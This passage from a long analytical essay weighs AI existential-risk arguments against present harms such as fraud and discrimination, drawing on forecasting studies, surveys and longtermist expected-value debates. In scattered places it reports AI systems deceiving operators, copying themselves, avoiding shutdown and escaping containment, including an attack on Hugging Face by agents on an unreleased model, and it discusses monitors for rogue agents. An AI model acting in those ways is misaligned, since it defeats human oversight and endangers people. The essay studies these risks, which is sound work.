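The five categories also don't include a separate one for disagreements about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that claims of existential risk make no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky describes a specific way in which an AI system could deceive its operators and escape. The models classed this as a factual disagreement. But the two could agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about whether a detailed story like Yudkowsky's is evidence.

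### Eight weeks of argument

For a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, so that each side could answer the other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

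*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the study, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

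| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

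The sceptics did little to cause the small drop in the concerned group's estimates. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement.

The last three rows of the table are more surprising than the first two. Both groups expected extremely capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close. The question about severe harm covered extinction, misalignment that halves the population, and misalignment, accidents or misuse that leave people with very low well-being, so it included some harms from human aims as well as from machines. The sceptics expected the danger to be spread over many centuries, while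 the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to general beliefs about the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, drove many large mammals to extinction. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's six premises must also be ready to trust such arguments.

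### Questions that would change minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would become less worried if it was no. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic's estimate and a typical concerned participant's only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

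The two groups mostly needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants would have learned most from answers to questions about alignment and research on it, and the sceptics from answers about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities and the economic effects of AI over the next few years, which take up much of the public debate, would have changed neither group's views much. Learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would have influenced both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to respond to good evidence, though it may also be ordinary conformity.

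The attack on Hugging Face comes fairly close to what the sceptics asked for, although OpenAI was able to shut the agents down. Asking the same 22 people the original question again would be an easy way to find out whether sceptics respond to demonstrations as they said they would.

Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their finding that the disagreement is mainly about forecasts and causes. It does support that finding for optimists and pessimists. But like their study, it grouped people by how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and it did not recruit anyone for thinking that surveillance or discrimination should come first. So neither study explains why people with different priorities disagree.

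### Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best-known survey that asks the same people about both kinds of concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 edition, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that each of six other scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, warranted substantial or extreme concern.

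These totals make it hard to claim that AI researchers as a profession care about only one kind of harm. But they don't show how many researchers hold both concerns. If 51% worry about inequality and 49% take extinction seriously, these could in principle be entirely different people. Respondents also gave a probability for one harm and a level of concern for the other, so their answers can't be used to rank the two.

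The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" also fit these researchers badly. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group, or about a third of all respondents, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey doesn't specify how extinction would happen, what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. He has a point, because a respondent who pictures a paperclip maximiser and one who pictures a dictator with an army of drones could give the same answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. It is, but the result would be more useful if the survey asked separately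 about danger from a machine's aims and danger from the aims of the people who use it.

### What evidence could settle

Koçak and colleagues suggest that evidence can resolve disagreements about forecasts, research and tests can narrow disagreements about causes, and disagreements about definitions and values need translation or negotiation. This is roughly right, but some causal claims are much easier to test than others. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did. They can also test whether AI monitors catch rogue agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the July attack, which gives LeCun some support. But a test on today's agents can't show that the same defence would work against a superintelligence, and if Yampolskiy is right, nobody would be able to learn from a test on a superintelligence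 itself.

Waiting will settle some forecasts, such as whether progress is gradual, but perhaps too late to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk tournament* examined 38 predictions from 2022 that had come due by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. This gives no reason to trust either group over the other, but it should lower the confidence of anyone who relies on AI developing slowly.

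Forecasts could also help separate the harm AI adds from the harm people would do anyway. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel to forecast, among other things, losses from cybercrime and the chance that a leading economy would slide into authoritarianism. For many questions, it asked panellists to assume particular rates of AI progress. If someone expects cybercrime losses of $30 billion with slow progress and $50 billion with fast progress, the extra $20 billion is their estimate of what faster progress adds. The estimate is still a judgement, but later data can partly check it.

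Weighing a small chance of extinction against a certainty of more fraud is a moral question that no measurement can settle, but researchers could find out how much of the dispute comes from different answers to it. They could ask people from both camps to divide a budget between the two problems, assuming the same 1% chance of catastrophe and the same losses from fraud. If the two camps divided it in much the same way, their disagreement would be mostly about probabilities. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same policy response. If many people share that view, the argument over the exact figure matters less than either side supposes.

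## Arguments for putting one concern before the other

People who agree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether to deal with it before fraud, discrimination and surveillance. If nobody knows how to reduce a large danger, extra funding may do more good if spent on a smaller one that a simple check would fix. An argument for putting one concern first therefore has to cover both how bad the problem is and what further work on it would achieve.

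### The case for catastrophe first

Most versions of this case use four premises:

1. **Scale.** Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come after them.
2. **Irreversibility.** A bank can refund a victim of fraud, and a court can compensate a rejected job applicant, but nobody could undo an extinction.
3. **Neglect.** Few people work on the problem, so each additional person can make a large difference.
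4. **Timing.** People have to prepare before the danger is visible, because a superintelligence that had already gone wrong might stop them from correcting it.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a stronger form, arguing that impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. The effects of most actions fade, so Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions that would last extremely long once the world entered them. Extinction is one, and a world under the control of a superintelligence could be another.

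Scale and irreversibility are reasons to put permanent disasters first, whether a paperclip maximiser or a person causes them. Greaves and MacAskill worry about an AI takeover, but also about an authoritarian leader who uses AI police and an AI army to crush all opposition, then hands power to a machine that shares his goals. Either regime could last as long as civilisation does.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues for taking catastrophe seriously without appealing to distant generations. He starts from a rule of risk management, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.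 Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats even that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. By this standard, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe is a thousand times too high.

Thorstad seems to put the burden of proof on the other side. In his paper on instrumental convergence, he writes that the unprecedented political concern about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. The two demands are compatible if they apply to different decisions, since weak evidence of a danger can justify investigating it without justifying drastic action. Price's rule supports research and monitoring that cost little compared with what they might prevent. It gives much less support to taking money away from the victims of existing harms, and Price doesn't ask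 for that. He wants the same community to work on both problems.

### What a small cut in risk is worth

To compare a sure benefit with an uncertain one, economists and philosophers usually multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the expected value. Suppose one project will certainly save 1,000 lives, and another slightly lowers the risk of human extinction. Their expected values are equal when

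reduction in risk × lives at stake = 1,000

| Lives that count | Number | Reduction in risk equal to 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 8 million |
| Future lives, cautious estimate | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 100 billion |

Counting future lives makes the required reduction 12,500 times smaller, on a cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ expected lives. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the longtermist paper derives the 10¹⁴ estimate from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives a century. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end figure. Greaves and MacAskill prefer 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious software, but they try to show that their argument still works with 10¹⁴.

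Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares work on AI safety with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. The spending would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, every $100 would save at least 100 lives in expectation, which is at least 4,000 times as many as bednets save.

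On the same assumptions, the spending is fairly good value even if future people count for nothing. Reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 of today's eight billion lives, at $12,500 each. Bednets would be about three times better value. But American government agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million, so a government that believed these assumptions would have good reason to spend the $1 billion without accepting longtermism.

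### Why the sums are contestable

The assumptions are open to doubt. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They consider someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 0.001% and that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. For this person, $100 saves 0.001 lives, which is much worse than bednets and 100,000 times lower than the earlier figure. They call this combination of views unreasonable, but concede that this is contentious. Unlike a disagreement about bednets, this one can't be settled with a trial.

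Their other examples make the reliance on guesswork clearer. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, spending on health systems to prevent an extinction-level pandemic saves 0.02 lives per $100, slightly fewer than bednets, and finding the remaining large asteroids saves only 0.00003. AI is the only one of the three that still saves more lives per $100 than bednets, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

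A reader commenting on the forum post *Strong longtermism is simply correct* argues that knowing some valuable project exists isn't enough to recommend a particular one. Someone has to estimate that project's value, and the estimate will contain errors. Suppose a funder considers 100 projects that are all exactly as good as bednets, but the estimates can be up to 100 times too high or too low. The project with the highest estimate will probably look dozens of times better than bednets, and the funder will choose it because of the error.

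It can also be uncertain whether an action will help or harm. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would have overlooked the value of science. This counts against the timing premise, because people who prepare before they can see a danger may prepare for the wrong one. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to suppose that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That is reasonable for a billion-dollar programme, but if a project is supposed to reduce the risk of extinction by only 10⁻¹¹, a one in a billion chance that it makes extinction 5% more likely would more than cancel the benefit. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people who are unsure what to do could fund research into the question, or save the money until a better opportunity appears.

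Someone who trusts the numbers may still refuse to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for sure and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call insisting on such gambles fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill regard the objection to fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

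They reply that avoiding fanaticism also has consequences that seem wrong. A long series of gambles could run from a sure thing to a one in a trillion chance, each with a very slightly lower probability than the last and a much larger prize. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must at some point refuse a tiny drop in probability however much the prize increases. They add that society's chances of making a difference may not be so tiny. A reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000 is ten times the risk of dying from cycling 35 miles, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. The case is weaker for a single donor, because if $10 billion buys that reduction, a gift of $10,000 buys a reduction of 1 in 100 billion.

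*Against longtermism*, a blog post from 2020, complains that anyone can defeat the case for any charity by "fiddling with the numbers". If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, reducing the risk by 10⁻²¹ is worth 1,000 lives, but almost nobody could say whether a given project achieves that reduction or none at all. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on minute probabilities. The objection is much weaker against a risk of several per cent, so it is a poor reason to ignore AI catastrophe if Carlsmith's estimates are anywhere near right.

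### Thorstad's model

Thorstad has a different objection, which accepts the use of expected value and gives future people full weight. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) takes a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value follows an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

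v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries at r. The cut prevents an extinction with probability f × r. Surviving the century is worth v / r, which is the value of this century, v, plus the value of the expected future after it. The expected value of the cut is the product of the two, f × v. A 10% cut is worth a tenth as much as one century, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes the cut more likely to prevent extinction, but it also makes the expected future worth less.

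This result undermines the usual practice of combining a very high risk with an astronomically valuable future. If the risk stays at 20% per century and each century contains ten billion lives, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, not 10¹⁴. The larger figure depends on the assumption that humanity will become much safer. With 50 billion lives at stake, the reduction in risk worth 1,000 lives is 2 × 10⁻⁸, only about six times smaller than the reduction needed if only living people count.

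A tenth of a century of human life is still worth a great deal, about a billion lives in this example. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that its benefits to people alive today might justify some of the work. He has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more important than, say, reducing poverty. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he gives further arguments that leading estimates of the value of this work are much too high.

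*High risk, low reward* relaxes several of the model's restrictive assumptions. If each century is more valuable than the last, because there are more people or they live better, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth more. But if the risk is 20% per century, the cut is still worth only half a century if value grows steadily, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century, which would be a remarkable achievement for anyone alive now, is worth just over half a century.

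Assuming that we live in a "time of perils", as many people who worry about extinction believe, makes a much larger difference. On this view, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by 10% if the risk is 20% per century until that period ends.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
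|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive, because a long life may follow. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. Reducing the risk now therefore has very high value only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low.

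Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall far and fast, and finds all of them inconclusive. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk so much so quickly. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on cleaning up pollution, but the best model of this treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI mostly blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century, out of a total risk of one in six, and a few colonists on Mars could hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

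He leaves out of the paper a fourth reason, the one that matters most here. A superintelligence that stayed on humanity's side might end the dangerous period by controlling the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that humanity doesn't face the risk from AI anew every century, as it does the risk from asteroids. Either superintelligence is impossible, or humanity goes through the transition to it once, and the danger from it is over if people survive.

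This is the best answer to the model, though it assumes a great deal. People who built one safe superintelligence might later build an unsafe one, unless the first prevented it. The authoritarian leader in Greaves and MacAskill's second scenario would also very much want to control a machine powerful enough to prevent it. Still, the answer can matter without being certain. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the bottom left cell of the table, and otherwise accepts the simple model, should value the cut at about 16 centuries. Most of that value depends on the 10%, which is a guess.

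### The case for existing harms first

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are among the best-known defenders of putting existing harms first. In 2023 they and two co-authors replied to the open letter that asked for a pause in AI training. They wrote that the harms from AI are real, present, and the result of what people and companies do, and they asked for regulation to enforce transparency and prevent the exploitation of workers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar views from the press. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would concentrate on known problems, such as biased data and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues note that critics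 have made this case mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, and that few academic papers develop it.

The case for putting existing harms first has several premises. These harms have victims we can name, and we have better evidence about what causes them. People who try a remedy can find out whether it worked. Those whom AI has already wronged have a claim to justice, and we can identify the people and companies responsible and hold them to account.

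The claim about victims is the weakest of these as it stands. An AI catastrophe in the next few years would kill people who are alive now, very probably including Deborah Del Mastro. It's natural to care more about someone with a name and a story than about a statistic, but the other victims would have names too. If being alive now is what gives a person's interests priority, the victims of both harms have equal priority, and the two concerns differ only in probability.

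A more serious advantage of putting existing harms first is that it is easier to tell whether the work is effective. When X restricted Grok's image feature, the number of images dropped, so anyone could see that the restriction had some effect. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety programme prevented. Some safety work does produce quick results, such as tests of whether inoculation prompting reduces misbehaviour, but those results concern today's models, and we don't know whether they will hold for a superintelligence.

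Certainty need not always outrank scale. Most people would give up a sure way to save 1,000 lives for an even chance of saving 10,000, at least if they could make such choices often. We need evidence to judge how much to trust an estimate. A funder can accept a figure of 10,000 lives without adjustment if it comes from a large trial. If the same figure came from an advocate's calculation, and similar calculations had usually been 20 times too high, a sensible funder would treat it as 500 and prefer the sure 1,000.

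Some people also dislike unclear odds for their own sake. Given an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with an unknown mixture, many prefer to bet on the first, whichever colour wins. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should care about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not in how much good they did themselves. Humanity's chances are already very unclear, and safety research may well make them less so.

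The argument from justice doesn't depend on comparing totals. An employer who has underpaid its staff owes them the money, even if a charity could do more good with it. Similarly, a company whose software wrongly rejected loan applicants can't excuse itself by donating to AI safety. But this kind of debt falls on those who caused the harm or profited from it. A foundation that did neither has a weaker reason to put these victims before others, and would still have to explain why it chose victims of biased software over children with malaria.

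Justice can also be a reason to worry about catastrophe. A company that exposes eight billion people to a risk of death, without asking them and for its own profit, wrongs them even if the disaster never happens. The law treats reckless driving as an offence even when nobody gets hurt.

Accountability can also be used to argue for putting either concern first. The University of Michigan School of Information's notice of Toyama's views lists fair contracts among the ways of managing AI, and a contract needs two parties who can be taken to court. X, a bank or a police department can change its behaviour next month. No courts would exist after an extinction, so accountability has to come before it. But the companies that might cause an extinction are as easy to identify as X, and California has already sued OpenAI over agents that the company failed to contain.

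### Which problems people neglect

Both sides say that the world neglects their problem. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill reported that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on the safety of superintelligence, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on it. They admit that their argument depends on this neglect, and that they aren't sure strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. The problem has since attracted much more attention. Thorstad mentions the British government's 2023 international summit and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, twenty times the old annual figure. That sum is still very little compared with what AI companies spend to make their systems more capable.

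Some existing harms get more attention than others. Fraud costs banks money, so they pay for software to detect it, and police forces and trade bodies publish figures on it. A job applicant rejected by a screening program usually doesn't find out why, and the employer has no financial reason to tell her. Researchers who want to study sexual images on X have to rely on a company that has blocked some of their work. Someone who wants to help where help is scarce therefore has more reason to work on hidden discrimination than on bank fraud.

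### When speculative no longer means distant

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the 78 election deepfakes, gave the most systematic case against organising policy around superintelligence in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that new abilities take a long time to become useful products, and that organisations take even longer to adapt their work to those products, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect the largest effects to take decades, leaving time to adapt. In a guide published later that year, they explain that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

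Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if, as far as anyone knows, its true probability could be zero. An asteroid strike is unlikely but not speculative, because asteroids have hit the Earth before. They think policymakers should mainly make society more resilient to many different problems, and should be wary of drastic measures against a danger that may not exist. Their caution about drastic measures is sensible. But if nobody knows whether a risk is zero or 10%, the average of the possibilities can still be too high to ignore.

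The attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that relies on slow adoption, because nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model, and caution among customers can't prevent harm from a system that escapes during testing. They could reply that the damage was limited and that ordinary security would have prevented it, which fits their view that AI needs the same kind of control as other dangerous technology.

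How speculative a danger is depends on the evidence for it, not on how distant it is. The two were easy to confuse when most experts expected very capable AI to be a problem for later generations. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the combined forecast of AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. One year later, the date had moved to 2047. By 2026, published forecasts for AI that could do most human mental work ranged from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond.

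The sooner a catastrophe is expected, the less the case for preventing it depends on longtermism. If it came in 2036, nearly all of its victims would be people alive today, so counting eight billion lives would be right. Few of those people would still be living in 2106, and someone who cared only about them would have little reason to prevent a catastrophe that late. An earlier date also makes preparation more urgent, though it leaves less time for slow research to pay off.

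The sceptical forecasts deserve as much attention. The researchers who gave 2047 in the survey also gave 2116 as the date by which there was an even chance that machines would have automated every occupation, though the two questions concern nearly the same abilities. Answers that depend so much on wording can't be precise. Even if very capable AI arrives early, it may not cause a disaster. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project expected extremely capable AI this century but thought humans would remain the main force shaping the future for centuries.

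Someone unsure about all these dates shouldn't plan for only one of them. If there is a one in five chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, some safety work has to start now, even though it will probably turn out that the work could have waited.

### Dividing the effort

Extra money spent on a problem usually achieves less as total spending grows, because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of an American survey that found over 90% of asteroids at least a kilometre wide for $71 million. On their figures, each $100 spent on that survey did more than 1,600 times as much good as $100 spent on finding the rest would do.

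If AI safety and work on existing harms both have diminishing returns, a society should fund each until the last pound spent on one does as much good as the last pound spent on the other. Suppose a government has £10 million to divide, and that spending £c million on preventing catastrophe produces a benefit of 2√c, while spending £e million on existing harms produces √e. Spending £8 million on catastrophe and £2 million on existing harms produces a total benefit of 7.1, compared with 6.3 from spending everything on catastrophe. Although any given sum does twice as much good when spent on catastrophe, the split does better because the first pounds spent on existing harms achieve more than the last ones spent on catastrophe.

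This result holds only if the two problems are roughly comparable in importance. If a given sum did a thousand times as much good when spent on catastrophe, the best division would leave about £10 for existing harms. Strong longtermists can therefore accept diminishing returns and still spend almost nothing on fraud or discrimination. The case for giving existing harms a substantial share has to rely on the earlier doubts about the longtermists' figures, or on duties of justice that the calculation leaves out.

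Nobody knows the shape of either curve, but funders can look for signs of it. They can ask what the last million achieved, such as how many wrongful rejections an audit of hiring software corrected, or how much earlier a new monitoring system would have caught escaping agents. Another grant may only raise salaries if several AI safety groups are competing for the same few researchers, whereas a regulator with one person investigating complaints about automated decisions could double the number of cases it handles by hiring a second.

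An individual donor has less reason to split their money between the two problems. A gift of £100 is too small to change what the next £100 achieves, so the donor can give it all to whichever problem currently offers the better opportunity and leave others to balance the funding. Skills matter more for people who give their time. A lawyer who has spent twenty years on employment discrimination would probably do more good by suing the maker of a biased hiring program than by retraining to study how AI systems form their goals.

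## Whether attention to one concern harms the other

Many critics of the debate about existential risk make the distraction argument, which is that attention to speculative AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms. If they are right, dividing effort between the two problems is more difficult, because the alarm that attracts funding for safety research also makes it harder to get anything done about fraud or biased software.

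### From open letters to a formal argument

The argument became prominent in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March calling for a pause. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

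*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the angry replies. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, argued that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or do not matter. He added that research funding and attention are limited. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from real issues. She suspected the statement was an attempt to slow down or misdirect the European Union's planned AI Act.

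In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replied that the worst dangers deserve attention even if they are unlikely. He drew a comparison with criminal courts, which put the burden of proof on the prosecution because a wrongful conviction is the worse mistake. He thought *Nature* could not have had the expertise to be so sure, and called its dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

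Price answers the claim that catastrophe is too unlikely to discuss, but talk about a real danger can still distract people from other problems. *Nature*'s suspicions about who benefits from the warnings are not evidence that the warnings are false. Finding out whether the warnings do distract people requires looking at what happened to public attention, funding and legislation.

Swoboda and colleagues made a start by writing the argument out as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

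- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians aim their proposals at AI that does not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry about existential risk.

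They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction. Their evidence is worth checking, both because one of them works for the Future of Life Institute and because the four effects need quite different kinds of evidence. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, but the time a parliament spends debating one bill is not available for another.

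### What headlines do to their readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the version about public attention in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact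 would be.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings compared with the control group. The earlier figures for the two rows about capability come from the first experiment, and those for the other rows come from the second.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
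| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correcting for the large number of comparisons, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them are statistically significant. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which partly replicated the other two. Based on that experiment's results, headlines about extinction are unlikely to reduce the perceived impact of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

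This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not stop people from worrying about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because someone who rates two problems separately can give both a high score. Hoes and Gilardi's first two experiments also included a ranking of risks and a petition to sign, which are closer to a real choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

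Another limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi chose what their participants read. Outside an experiment, editors choose, and an editor with room for one story about AI may drop the one about a biased lender. Readers could then become less aware of present harms even if no headline changed their minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but regards the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

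Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data suggesting that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as existential risk became more prominent. But interest in AI as a whole was rising quickly. If, for example, searches about ethics rose from 10 to 12 while searches about all AI risks rose from 20 to 60, the share about ethics would have fallen from half to a fifth. Whether such a drop counts as distraction depends on how many searches about ethics there would have been without the talk of extinction, which we can't infer from the totals.

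Warnings of extinction may not hold attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, someone who wants the public to care about a paperclip maximiser has a practical reason to talk about harms to everyday life.

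### Money and researchers

The Future of Life Institute (2018) denied that immediate and longer-term safety were competing for a fixed pie of funding. It described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because the two problems attract different people. Someone who cares most about social justice is more likely to work on algorithmic bias, and would not otherwise have devoted that time or money to superintelligence.

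This is plausible for private donors, though the institute raises money for one of the two causes. It is less plausible where a single budget covers both. If a government sets up a body with 100 staff to test AI for discrimination and later asks it to test for loss of control too, the new tests take staff from the old ones unless the budget grows. The same is true of a company's safety department, or a university that can hire only one lecturer. Bristow and colleagues report the critics' complaint that people worried about existential risk have been better organised, and more successful at recruiting students and getting allies into influential positions. The other side disputes that this imbalance exists.

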